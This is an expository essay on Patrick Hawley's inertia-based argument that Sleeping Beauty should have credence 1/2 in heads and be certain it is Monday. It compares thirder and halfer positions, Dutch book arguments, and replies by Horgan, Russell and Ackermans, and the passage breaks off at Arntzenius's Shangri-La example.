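# Patrick Hawley's inertia argument for the answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem

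## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the standard answers

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about rational belief. A fair coin determines how often a woman, Beauty, is woken during an experiment, and the puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin lands heads. Most philosophers answer either 1/2 or 1/3. In *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, Patrick Hawley (2010) defends 1/2, arguing that Beauty neither gains nor loses evidence relevant to the toss from the time she goes to sleep to the time she wakes. Others had already made this point, but Hawley adds a premise that defenders of 1/3 accept, and concludes that when Beauty wakes on Monday she should be certain that it is Monday.

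### The experiment

On Sunday the researchers tell Beauty everything they are going to do. After she goes to sleep that evening, they will toss a fair coin. On Monday they will wake her briefly and put her back to sleep, however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she will then sleep until Wednesday morning. If it lands tails, they will erase her memory of the Monday waking while she sleeps, wake her briefly on Tuesday, and put her back to sleep until Wednesday morning. In either case, they will wake her on Wednesday morning and immediately tell her that the experiment is over.

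When Beauty wakes on Monday, how strongly should she believe that the coin lands heads?

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which brought the puzzle to most philosophers' attention, specifies that the drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. A Tuesday waking would therefore seem to her exactly like a Monday one, with Sunday evening as her last memory. But the drug erases her memory only on Monday night, and only after tails. The question is about Beauty when she has just woken on Monday and has forgotten nothing, so if her confidence in heads ought to have changed since Sunday, the drug cannot be the reason.

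### Terms and labels

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For example, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hawley uses the term "degree of belief" instead.

A self-locating proposition is about who, where or when one is, and its truth can change with time. For example, "it is Monday" is true for a day and then false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses an example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. He knew from the start that someone was making a mess, but only later realized that he was that shopper. Similarly, even if Beauty knew that the coin landed tails and that she would wake twice, she could still wonder which of the two wakings this one was.

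Conditionalization is the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence. When you learn E, you set your new credence in A to your old credence in A given E, which is your old credence that A and E are both true divided by your old credence in E. You lower your credence in every possibility that E excludes to zero and scale up the rest until they sum to 1. If you roll a fair die and learn only that the number is even, your credence in a six goes from 1/6 to 1/3.

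David Lewis proposed the Principal Principle in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* as the link between credence and chance. If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, your credence that it will land heads should be 1/2. This holds even if the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, so long as you remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. But the principle applies only if you have no evidence of the kind Lewis calls inadmissible, such as a reliable witness's report of how the noon toss came out. If you have such a report, you should believe it, whatever the chance was beforehand.

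Hawley's labels for Beauty's possible situations are these:

- HMON: the coin lands heads and it is Monday
- TMON: the coin lands tails and it is Monday
- TTUE: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday
- HTUE: the coin lands heads and it is Tuesday

Beauty sleeps through HTUE, so on waking she can divide her credence only among HMON, TMON and TTUE. If P denotes the credences she should have when she wakes on Monday, then P(HMON) + P(TMON) + P(TTUE) = 1. She wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, so P(HEADS) = P(HMON). Her credence that it is Monday is P(MON) = P(HMON) + P(TMON).

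### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga gives a quick argument for each answer. The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty was sure on Sunday that the coin was fair and knew all along that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind. Those who answer 1/3 can point out that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. Elga sides with 1/3 (philosophers call people who do so thirders), but he rests his case on a different, two-step argument about a single run.

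Suppose first that Beauty, having just woken, learns that the coin landed tails. She is then in TMON or TTUE. The two feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both; only the day differs. Elga holds that even a very restricted principle of indifference requires her to give them equal credence. By conditionalization, these credences equal her current credences conditional on tails, so P(TMON) = P(TTUE).

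Suppose instead that she learns it is Monday, which leaves HMON and TMON. The researchers do not need the coin until they decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday night. Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should not depend on when they toss it, so we may assume they wait until Monday night. Beauty then knows that it is Monday and that the fair coin has not yet been tossed, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Hawley treats this as an application of the Principal Principle. By conditionalization again, P(HEADS | MON) = 1/2, so P(HMON) = P(TMON).

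All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. P(HEADS) is 1/3.

Elga openly accepts the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads should fall from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has suffered no mental mishap and has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be. He attributes the change to her position in time, which had no bearing on the coin on Sunday but does on Monday. On Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by her credence in each day: (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3. If her credence in heads given Monday is 1/2, any credence in Tuesday lowers her overall credence in heads below 1/2.

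### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered Elga in 2001, starting from the quick argument for 1/2, whose premise is that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. Beauty already knew that she would wake, so she gains no such evidence by waking, and P(HEADS) stays at 1/2. Lewis agreed with Elga that the two tails wakings should get equal credence, so he assigned 1/2 to HMON and 1/4 each to TMON and TTUE.

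The problem arises when someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. Her credence in Monday was 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so conditionalizing gives a new credence in heads of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Her credence in heads rises because learning that it is not Tuesday rules out one of the two situations in which the coin lands tails, and none in which it lands heads. But the coin may not have been tossed yet. In that case, Beauty must be twice as confident of heads as of tails, even though she knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it.

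Lewis accepted this. He could not avoid it by insisting on an early toss, since he agreed with Elga that the timing makes no difference. He relied instead on the proviso to his own principle. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, quotes him as saying that when Beauty hears that it is Monday, she gets evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it". On this view such evidence is inadmissible, much like the witness's report, so the Principal Principle does not require her credence to be 1/2. Bostrom points out that this fits Lewis's wider theory of chance. If chances are a kind of summary of the patterns of events in the world, they leave out where in the world you are, so knowing them need not make that information redundant.

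It is a consistent way out, but it does not make 2/3 any easier to believe, and Bostrom raises two objections. First, if "I am not yet in the future" can be relevant to the coin, it is unclear why "I am now in the experiment, and no longer in Sunday" cannot be, and Lewis offers no argument for treating them differently. Second, the result looks much worse in a more extreme case. Suppose the coin is tossed ten times, and Beauty wakes only once if all ten tosses land heads but on a million successive days otherwise, forgetting each waking in turn. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, yet once she learns that this is her first waking, Lewis's reasoning raises her credence in ten heads to about 99.8%, by Bostrom's reckoning. She should then accept a bet that pays $1,000 on ten heads and costs her $100,000 otherwise, which Bostrom thinks would be crazy.

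Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, reports that most published positions are thirder positions and describes the rise above 1/2 as a bitter pill. People who accept that rise are called Lewisian halfers.

### Double halfing

Double halfers, such as Bostrom, agree with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and with Elga that it should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. But Bostrom, like Lewis, starts with credences of 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday. Conditionalizing these on Monday gives a credence of 2/3 in heads, so Bostrom has to explain why the rule doesn't lead Beauty to that answer.

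Bostrom proposes that the rule, properly applied, does not yield 2/3. Before Beauty hears the news, her credence in heads given that she is in HMON or TMON is 2/3. But those labels describe a Beauty who does not know what day it is. When she hears the news, she learns that she is a Beauty who does know the day, in either a heads world or a tails world. Her earlier self gave this zero credence, because she was sure that she did not know the day. A credence conditional on something with zero credence is undefined, so her earlier credences do not constrain her later ones, and Bostrom concludes that she can settle on 1/2 without breaking the rule. However, the same could be said about almost anything a person learns, since learning something always puts the person in a slightly different position. Bostrom replies that this shift is usually harmless and can be ignored, but that Sleeping Beauty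 is a special case in which it cannot. His proposal therefore depends heavily on judging which cases are special.

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, replaces the rule. Beauty first divides her credence among the ways the world might be, then divides each share among the positions she might occupy in that world. Learning that it is Monday rules out one of her possible positions in the tails world but does not rule out the tails world. Her credences in heads and tails therefore both stay at 1/2, with all of her credence in tails now on Monday.

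Meacham has a general reason for wanting a new rule. Someone who watches an accurate clock is certain at 9:00 that it is 9:00. Ordinary conditionalization never lowers a certainty, so a minute later she would still have to be certain that it is 9:00. Conditionalization clearly needs some repair, but it is less clear that the clock example supports Meacham's. Beauty goes from being unsure of the day to being sure of it, and ordinary conditionalization already handles that kind of change.

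Meacham's rule also has a strange consequence, which he describes. Suppose that after tails, the researchers put Beauty in a black room on Monday and a white room on Tuesday, and that after heads, they toss a second coin to choose the color of her Monday room. Beauty wakes with her eyes shut and a credence of 1/2 in heads. When she opens them and sees black walls, she can exclude half of her heads possibilities (the ones with a white room) but no tails world, since every tails world contains a black-room waking. Her credence in heads falls to (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. White walls would have the same effect, so she knows before looking that her credence in heads will drop to 1/3.

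### What the three answers share

| | P(HMON) | P(TMON) | P(TTUE) | P(MON) | Credence in heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer (Bostrom) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Every row gives Tuesday some credence. Thirders and halfers disagree about how much, and the two kinds of halfer disagree about what should happen to that credence when Beauty learns the day, but they all hold that on waking she should be unsure whether it is Monday, so 0 < P(MON) < 1. This hardly seems to need an argument, since a Tuesday waking would feel the same to her. Hawley calls it the unquestioned assumption of the literature. It also causes the halfers' difficulties, because they give Tuesday a credence of 1/4. On Lewis's view, redistributing that quarter when Beauty learns it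 is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3, and double halfers have to revise conditionalization to avoid this result.

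## Hawley's argument from inertia to certainty that it is Monday

### The inertia principle

Hawley begins with an ordinary belief, that a man called Slippery Slim is guilty. If you have good reason to be confident of this on Monday and learn nothing more about the case by Tuesday, you should be just as confident then. You should reconsider if you learn that Slim has an alibi or that someone else has confessed. Perhaps you should also be less confident if you forget why you suspected him, or if something damages your ability to think.

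Hawley calls the principle behind this "inertia". Suppose you should have credence d in a proposition at one time. If your cognitive faculties stay in order until some later time, and you neither gain nor lose relevant evidence, you should still have credence d at the later time.

Inertia is about the credences you should have, which may differ from the ones you do have. Hawley imagines Confused Cal, whose credence that Cleveland won the pennant goes from 1/3 on Sunday to 1/2 on Monday although his evidence has not changed. Cal is not a counterexample to inertia, since he may have a credence he shouldn't have. For the same reason, thirders cannot settle the matter by stipulating that Beauty wakes up unsure of the day. They need to show that she ought to be unsure.

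Hawley argues that Beauty meets the conditions for inertia between Sunday night and Monday morning. Her faculties are in order, because she has only slept. She has not forgotten any evidence, because the researchers erase nothing until Monday night. Waking gives her no new evidence about the coin, because she expected to wake. She may now be able to think "I am awake now", which she could not truly have thought about this moment on Sunday, but as the philosopher Roger White argues in a passage Hawley quotes, it is hard to see what that has to do with the coin. By the Principal Principle, her credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday, and by inertia it should still be 1/2 on Monday.

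Few thirders answer this by rejecting inertia. Most say Beauty gains relevant evidence, and some say she loses it. In *Sleeping Beauty Meets Monday*, Karlander and Spectre defend 1/3 while keeping an even stricter principle, that only new relevant evidence can justify a change of credence. Even Elga, who says Beauty gets no new information, could keep inertia. He means only information that rules out a way the world might be, so he could treat what Beauty learns about her place in time as another kind of evidence.

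Inertia is not plausible for propositions that stop being true. If you lie awake in a dark, silent room, you should gradually become less confident that it is still Sunday, even if no new evidence reaches you. Inertia is therefore safe to apply to "the coin lands heads" or "Slim is guilty", but not to "it is Sunday". Beauty also cannot use inertia to conclude that it is Monday, because her credence in that was 0 on Sunday evening, and carrying it over would be absurd.

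Second, if the coin lands tails, inertia does not apply to the night between Monday and Tuesday, because the researchers tamper with Beauty's memory. Hawley instead reasons that because the drug resets her beliefs, all her credences will be the same on both days. If she is certain on Monday that it is Monday, she will be just as certain on Tuesday, when she will be wrong. He uses the term "optimistic policy" for being certain at every waking that it is Monday.

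### From two premises to Monday

To get from inertia to certainty about the day, Hawley needs one more premise, which thirders accept. The argument has two premises:

1. P(HEADS | MON) = 1/2
2. P(HEADS) = 1/2

Premise (2) is the result of applying inertia. Premise (1) is about Beauty's credence in heads on the supposition that it is Monday. By the definition of conditional credence,

P(HEADS | MON) = P(HEADS and MON) / P(MON).

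If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so P(HEADS and MON) is just P(HEADS). That gives

P(HEADS | MON) = P(HEADS) / P(MON).

Premise (1) sets the left-hand side to 1/2, so P(MON) = 2 × P(HEADS). By premise (2), P(HEADS) is 1/2, so P(MON) = 1.

The same result follows without the algebra. Beauty gives half her credence to heads, and all of that half goes to heads-and-Monday. Premise (1) requires her to give tails-and-Monday the same credence as heads-and-Monday, so the other half goes there and none is left for Tuesday.

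Premise (1) requires only that Beauty be twice as confident of Monday as of heads, which by itself favors neither side. A thirder who accepts it must have a credence of 2/3 in Monday, and a halfer must have a credence of 1. Karlander and Spectre point out this relation and use it against halfers. They assume that Beauty does not know on waking that it is Monday, and conclude that a halfer's credence in heads must rise above 1/2 when she finds out. Hawley avoids that result by rejecting their assumption.

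Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, considers a rule that yields Hawley's answer without premise (1). The rule is a version of conditionalization for beliefs whose truth changes with time. It says that your new credence in A should be your earlier credence that A would be true after the update, given that your new evidence would be true then. On Sunday evening Beauty is certain that it will be Monday when she next wakes, and her credence in heads is 1/2. When she wakes, the rule therefore makes her certain that it is Monday and keeps her credence in heads at 1/2. Unlike inertia, this rule applies to "it is Monday". But Schwarz thinks it suits only people who can count on keeping their memories, and adopts the Lewisian halfer position.

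### The case for premise (1)

Hawley gives two arguments for premise (1). The first, from Elga, is that once Beauty hears that it is Monday, her credence in heads should match the chance of heads on a fair toss that may not have happened yet. The second uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. If your credences would lead you to accept such a set, that is some reason to think they are flawed.

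Christopher Hitchcock had already proposed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a bet that pays $20 if it lands heads. She loses $5 either way, because after heads she loses $15 and gains $10, while after tails she gains $15 but loses $10 twice. But a halfer has good reason to refuse the waking bet. If she expects to do the same thing at both wakings, accepting it means winning $10 after heads and losing $20 after tails, for an expected loss of $5.

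Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, construct a Dutch book that avoids this problem. In their version, Beauty hears on Monday afternoon that it is Monday, and only then makes the second bet. The bookmaker sleeps, wakes and loses his memory along with her, so he never knows anything she doesn't.

On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. This seems fair to her, since her credence in tails is 1/2. Let z be her credence in heads after she hears that it is Monday. She now pays $30z for a bet that pays $30 if the coin lands heads, which also seems fair. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she is sure to receive $30, and her net gain in dollars is

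30 − 15 − 30z = 15 − 30z.

For a Lewisian halfer, z = 2/3. The second bet costs her $20, and she loses $5 however the coin lands. If z were below 1/2, the bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by selling her a bet on heads on Sunday and one on tails on Monday. She breaks even only if z = 1/2. Conditionalizing gives this value both for a thirder, as (1/3)/(2/3), and for Hawley, as (1/2)/1. The Dutch book therefore counts against Lewis's position but gives no reason to prefer 1/3 to Hawley's version of 1/2.

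The bets also do not establish premise (1). They show, at most, what Beauty's credence should be after she hears the news, while premise (1) is about her conditional credence when she wakes. Conditionalization links the two, but double halfers, whose z is also 1/2, do not accept that link in its usual form.

Hawley calls the force of Dutch book arguments debatable, and Schwarz shows that thirders are open to a Dutch book too. Suppose Beauty is a thirder. On Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, she accepts a deal that gains her $8 if the coin lands heads and loses her $7 if it lands tails, so she expects to gain 50 cents. After waking, when her credence in heads is 1/3, she accepts another that loses her $9 on heads and gains her $6 on tails, so she expects to gain $1. Together, the deals lose her $1 whichever way the coin lands.

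Schwarz has the second offer come at every waking, because an offer that came only on Monday would tell her what day it is. After tails, the deal takes effect only if she accepts it both times, and it then pays out just once. A thirder will still accept if she is confident enough that, after tails, she would also accept at the other waking. Avoiding sure losses is therefore not a reason to be a thirder, and the argument from chance supports premise (1) better.

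### How Hawley differs from other halfers

Schwarz calls Hawley's position steadfast halfing. The table compares it with the three standard answers.

| | P(HEADS) | P(MON) | Credence in heads after learning it is Monday | Premise or rule rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Premise (2) |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | Premise (1) |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | Premise (1), and the usual application of conditionalization |
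| Steadfast halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | Neither premise; rejects Elga's indifference step |

Halfers agree on inertia. Lewis relied on much the same idea, and his credences satisfy premise (2) just as Hawley's do. Hawley adds certainty that it is Monday, which lets a halfer keep both the Principal Principle and ordinary conditionalization. A steadfast halfer is already certain that it is Monday, so hearing it gives her no reason to change her credence in heads.

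Hawley slightly overstates the case when he writes that everyone before him had rejected this position without discussing it. Schwarz credits Frank Arntzenius with noticing, in papers from 2002 and 2003, that the usual norms for updating beliefs lead to this position. Arntzenius took this as a sign that those norms don't account for the danger of memory loss.

### Replies to two arguments for 1/3

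If Beauty should be certain that it is Monday, then HMON, TMON and TTUE cannot all deserve equal credence. Two of the best-known arguments for 1/3 are meant to show that they do. Before giving his own argument, Hawley answers both by provisionally assuming that P(MON) = 1 and asking where each would then go wrong.

Hawley accepts the half of Elga's argument that makes HMON and TMON equal, and he thinks both should be 1/2. He objects to the other half, in which Beauty learns that the coin landed tails and divides her credence equally between Monday and Tuesday. If she was already certain that it was Monday, conditionalizing on tails leaves her certain, so she gives Tuesday no credence. Hawley could keep the equal division by giving up conditionalization for this case, but he thinks that would be ad hoc, so he rejects the indifference principle instead.

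Hawley also identifies a gap in Elga's defense of that principle in a later paper. By Hawley's account, Elga shows that if you should give some credence to each of two situations that feel the same and belong to the same possible world, you should give them equal credence. It does not follow that if you should give some credence to one, you should give some to the other. Someone who gives TMON 1/2 and TTUE zero violates only the second claim, which Elga has not established. Hawley is right about the gap, but it does not show that Beauty may give TTUE no credence.

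The other argument comes from Arntzenius and Cian Dorr, who change the story so that the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, quotes Dorr's version. After tails, Beauty gets the usual drug. After heads, she gets a weaker one that only delays her memories of Monday, so they return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday, and she realizes what day it is and that the coin landed heads.

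When she first wakes in this version, she should give 1/4 to each of HMON, TMON, HTUE and TTUE. If a minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out HTUE. The other three possibilities remain equally likely, so each rises to 1/3. Dorr holds that she is now in the same position, in every way that matters, as Beauty in the original story, whose credence in heads should therefore also be 1/3.

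Hawley replies that when no memories return, Beauty learns not only that HTUE is false but also that she is in a situation like the original one. In the original, she should be certain that it is Monday, so she learns that it is Monday. Conditionalizing on this changes her credences from 1/4 in each of the four possibilities to 1/2 in HMON and 1/2 in TMON.

Hawley assumes what he should prove when he says that Beauty learns it is Monday. If it were Tuesday and the coin had landed tails (TTUE), the first minute would pass in the same way, with no memories returning. Beauty therefore has no reason to rule out TTUE, to which she gave a credence of 1/4 when the minute began. Hawley's only ground for saying she learns it is Monday is his view of the original case, which Dorr's variant is supposed to test. Even if we accept that view as a working hypothesis, it is odd that Beauty should go from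 a credence of 1/2 in Monday to certainty because no memories returned.

A better reply, which Hawley mentions in a footnote, is to deny that the two cases are alike. Bradley accepts Dorr's figures for the variant but argues that they do not carry over to the original. In the variant, Beauty might have learned from returning memories that the coin landed heads. That would have raised her credence in heads to 1, so the memories' failure to return should lower it. In the original, she never waits to see whether she will learn that the coin landed heads.

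Schwarz finds another difference. In the variant, Beauty knows on Sunday that she will have her waking beliefs twice however the coin lands, whereas in the original she will have them twice only after tails. Neither reply requires her to be certain that it is Monday, so any halfer can use either. Thirders can still ask, as Dorr does, why a minute's delay should make such a difference.

### The standoff with thirders

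Thirders can answer Hawley by reversing his argument, which leaves it equally valid. They accept premise (1) and think it obvious that P(MON) is less than 1. Since P(MON) is twice P(HEADS), P(HEADS) must then be less than 1/2, so premise (2) is false. Either Beauty has gained or lost relevant evidence, or the inertia principle is mistaken.

Hawley accepts that intuition does not decide between his view and the thirders'. It seems clear that Beauty would wonder what day it was and would learn something if somebody told her. It seems equally clear that nothing she learned or lost by Monday morning bears on how the coin lands. Each side starts from one of these intuitions and has to give up the other. Their principles don't distinguish them either, since both sides accept conditionalization and the Principal Principle, and most thirders accept inertia.

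Hawley settles on 1/2 because nobody has explained, to his satisfaction, what relevant evidence Beauty gains or loses. If her credence in heads ought to fall, thirders should be able to say why, and he finds that their best attempts fail.

But Hawley also has a change in belief to explain. Beauty goes from no credence in "it is Monday" on Sunday evening to certainty on Monday morning, and a thirder can fairly ask what evidence justifies this. The two premises imply that she should be certain, but they don't identify any such evidence. Hawley's case is therefore strongest if thirders have no explanation of their own. Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, thinks they have a simple one: Beauty learns that she woke up today, which is evidence against heads given what she knows about the experiment.

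## Does Beauty gain or lose relevant evidence when she wakes?

### Horgan's proposal and Hawley's poster

Thirders who keep inertia can argue that Beauty must gain relevant evidence when she wakes, because her credence in heads should fall. But this argument will persuade only people who already accept 1/3, and it does not explain what the evidence is or why it bears on the coin toss. Hawley thinks the most developed explanation is Terry Horgan's.

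According to Horgan, Beauty learns "I was awakened today by the experimenters". To measure the effect of this information, she first sets it aside, along with the fact that she is awake now. She keeps what she knew on Sunday about the experiment and adds only that today is Monday or Tuesday. That leaves four possibilities, including HTUE (heads and Tuesday), in which she sleeps all day. Horgan holds that her remaining information supports all four equally, so each gets a preliminary probability of 1/4, and heads gets 1/2. Beauty then restores the fact that the experimenters woke her today, which rules out HTUE. The other three possibilities rise to 1/3 each, and since only one of them includes heads, the probability of heads falls to 1/3.

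Pust (2013), in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge*, objects that a probability of this kind must be a credence someone could rationally have. He argues that nobody could rationally doubt the claim "I am awake now", so it already has probability 1 and Beauty cannot update on it. Horgan answers that his probabilities measure how strongly some information supports a hypothesis, whether or not anyone could have only that information. Schwarz sides with Horgan and adds that Beauty need not be unconscious on Tuesday after heads, since she could be dreaming.

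Hawley accepts Horgan's two-stage method for the sake of argument and adds a detail to the story. On Sunday, a poster for the ballet *Sleeping Beauty* hangs on the outside of Beauty's door, out of sight from her room. If the coin lands tails, the poster stays up throughout the experiment. If the coin lands heads, the researchers take it down at midnight on Monday, while she sleeps, and put it back 24 hours later. Beauty sees the poster on her way in and knows the whole plan.

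Whenever Beauty wakes during the experiment, she is still certain that the poster is on the door. She is right, because she sleeps through the only day it is missing. She also knows that it is missing on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Together, these facts rule out HTUE. Hawley argues that because she was already certain of both on Sunday, they belong to the information that Horgan tells her to keep. HTUE then has a preliminary probability of 0, and putting back the fact that the experimenters woke her changes nothing.

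Horgan could say that waking is relevant in the original story but not in the poster version. Hawley replies that the other arguments for 1/3 work equally well in the poster version. A thirder who denied that waking is relevant there would still think that Beauty's credence should fall, but could no longer explain why.

However, it matters how Beauty knows, on waking, that the poster is still there. Seeing it on Sunday is not enough, because she knows that it might be gone by Tuesday. Similarly, if you see at noon that a shop is open and you know that it closes at five, you can be sure later that it is still open only if you know that it is not yet five. Beauty could be sure of the poster because she knows that it is Monday. Otherwise, she has to infer that it is there from the fact that she is awake and that it is never missing when she is awake. Her certainty about the poster then depends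 on knowing that she is awake, so Horgan can set both aside together.

Hawley anticipates part of this objection. "The poster is on the door" is a tensed sentence, so when Beauty thinks it on Monday, she may have different information from when she thought it on Sunday. Hawley replies that she remains certain throughout that the sentence is true, even if the information changes. She may have to be awake to think about "today", but she can rule out HTUE without using the fact that she is awake. He suggests that the same holds without a poster. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that "Today is Tuesday and the coin lands heads" is false, and she is still certain of this on Monday, which is enough to rule out HTUE.

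But her reason for being certain has changed. On Sunday, she knew the sentence was false because it was Sunday. On Monday, she needs another reason, and inertia cannot give her one because it does not carry over beliefs whose truth changes with the day. The new reason could be that she is awake, which is Horgan's evidence, or that it is Monday, which is what Hawley wants to prove. The poster therefore refutes Horgan only if Beauty can already tell what day it is.

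### Russell's argument that waking is relevant

Russell reaches 1/3 without asking Beauty to set aside the fact that she is awake. In Russell's example, you wake up with no idea where you are or what day it is. You notice that you woke up today, and you find three index cards you know are trustworthy. You learn from the first card that it is Monday or Tuesday, and from the second that someone has flipped a fair coin. The four combinations of day and coin now have a probability of 1/4 each. You learn from the third card that you do not wake up on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. Since you did wake up, you can rule out heads and Tuesday, and the other three combinations rise to 1/3 each.

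Russell bases the starting figures on the conventions of probability puzzles rather than on a general principle of indifference, which would be controversial. If a goat is behind one of three doors in a puzzle, readers assume the goat is equally likely to be behind each door unless they have a reason not to.

When Beauty wakes on Monday, she knows everything you know in this story. She learned the rule about Tuesday earlier, but Russell argues that the order doesn't affect what the evidence supports. The poster gives Beauty a second way to rule out HTUE, but her evidence still supports heads to degree 1/3. Similarly, a first witness's testimony is still relevant even if a second witness adds nothing to it.

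Russell also imagines a bystander who knows the plan and is awake on both days but cannot tell which day it is. If he sees Beauty wake, he gains evidence against heads, since she was certain to wake today if the coin landed tails but not if it landed heads. Beauty observes the same fact when she wakes, so Russell thinks it should count against heads for her too.

If the bystander sees her sleep through the day instead, he can be certain of heads. Before he looks, he gives a probability of 3/4 to seeing her wake, which would lower his credence in heads to 1/3, and 1/4 to seeing her sleep, which would raise it to 1. The average is (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2, his credence before looking. Beauty can never observe herself sleeping through Tuesday, so she can only get evidence against heads. This looks suspicious, because if she knows on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3 when she wakes, it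 seems she should lower it straight away.

Russell replies that evidence can be one-sided in this way. Suppose you would like to find out that you are popular but would rather not find out that you are unpopular. A friend who knows the truth agrees to wake you tonight if you are popular and to let you sleep if you are not. If you find yourself awake, you have evidence that you are popular, and you cannot find yourself asleep. The rule that possible gains and losses must balance applies only if you would learn something in every case, and here you learn nothing if you stay asleep.

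In this example, you do not know in advance whether your friend will wake you, whereas Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will wake on Monday, so doing so does not surprise her. At most, she learns that today is a day on which she wakes, and that is news only if she does not already know that today is Monday.

Russell's direct reply to Hawley turns on the same point. He argues that waking is relevant to the coin, given what else Beauty knows about the experiment, so Hawley is wrong to dismiss it. If 1/2 is nevertheless right, it is because she also has evidence that it is Monday, which exactly offsets the evidence from waking:

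| Evidence included | HMON | TMON | HTUE | TTUE | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin; it is Monday or Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Also: she woke today, and would not wake on Tuesday after heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Also: it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If Beauty first takes into account that it is Monday, the probability of heads is 1/2 before she considers that she woke, and it stays at 1/2 afterward. Hawley can then say that nothing she learns changes the odds overall, but only if she has evidence that it is Monday. This is a problem because he uses the irrelevance of waking to argue that she should be certain of the day. If waking is irrelevant only because she can already tell the day, he needs another reason to think she can.

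Halfers could also challenge the step from 1/4 to 1/3. In a footnote, Russell credits Bernhard Salow with the suggestion that Beauty knows not only that HTUE is false but also that the experimenters' plan guarantees it, and that this extra information might be evidence about how the coin landed. A halfer could choose starting probabilities so that the probability of heads stays at 1/2 after Beauty learns about such a plan. Russell thinks those starting probabilities would be poorly motivated, but he calls this approach an interesting one for halfers to pursue.

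### Ackermans's dreaming Beauty

Lewisian halfers rely on a principle close to inertia, that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, and Ackermans uses it against them. In Ackermans's example, Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and again early on Tuesday, and can reason in it as well as she does awake. During the dream she has the same evidence as she will have on waking, except that nobody has woken her yet. Lewis holds that being woken is irrelevant to the coin, so by his own principle her credence in heads during the dream should still be 1/2.

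In Lewis's version of the experiment, the researchers erase Beauty's memory on Monday night however the coin lands. The dreaming Beauty therefore cannot rule out HTUE. Some of her credence in heads goes to that possibility, which leaves less than 1/2 for HMON. Let x be her credence in HMON. When the researchers wake her, she rules out HTUE and conditionalizes:

P(HEADS) = x / (x + 1/2)

This is below 1/2 whenever x is below 1/2. If she divided her credence in heads equally between the two days, x is 1/4 and P(HEADS) is 1/3. Lewisian halfers accept conditionalization on evidence about the day, so they cannot easily reject the last step.

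A halfer could object that Beauty has no such dreams in the original story. Ackermans replies that having dreamed gives her no evidence about the coin, so if credence depends only on evidence, hers should be the same with or without the dreams. To keep the objection, the halfer would have to say that credence also depends on something else.

Ackermans accepts that the argument does not refute Hawley's position. If Beauty is certain during the dream that it is Monday, she gives HTUE zero credence, so x is 1/2 and the formula gives 1/2.

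The argument also fails in Hawley's version of the experiment, even for a Lewisian halfer, because the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. If she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember waking on Monday. She has no such memory, so she can rule out HTUE before anyone wakes her, and waking rules out nothing further. Ackermans concedes this too. A thirder could say that the missing memory is evidence against heads, and that Beauty's credence in heads should already be 1/3 while she is dreaming. But halfers who deny that waking is relevant will deny this for the same reasons.

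### Shangri-La and the loss of evidence

Beauty forgets nothing between Sunday and Monday, so thirders who think she loses evidence need to explain how. Some appeal to a story by Arntzenius. You are traveling to Shangri-La, and a fair coin decides whether you go by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If you go by the sea, the guardians of the city replace your memories of the journey with false memories of the mountains as you pass through the gates, but if you go by the mountains, they leave your memory alone. You know all this before you set out.

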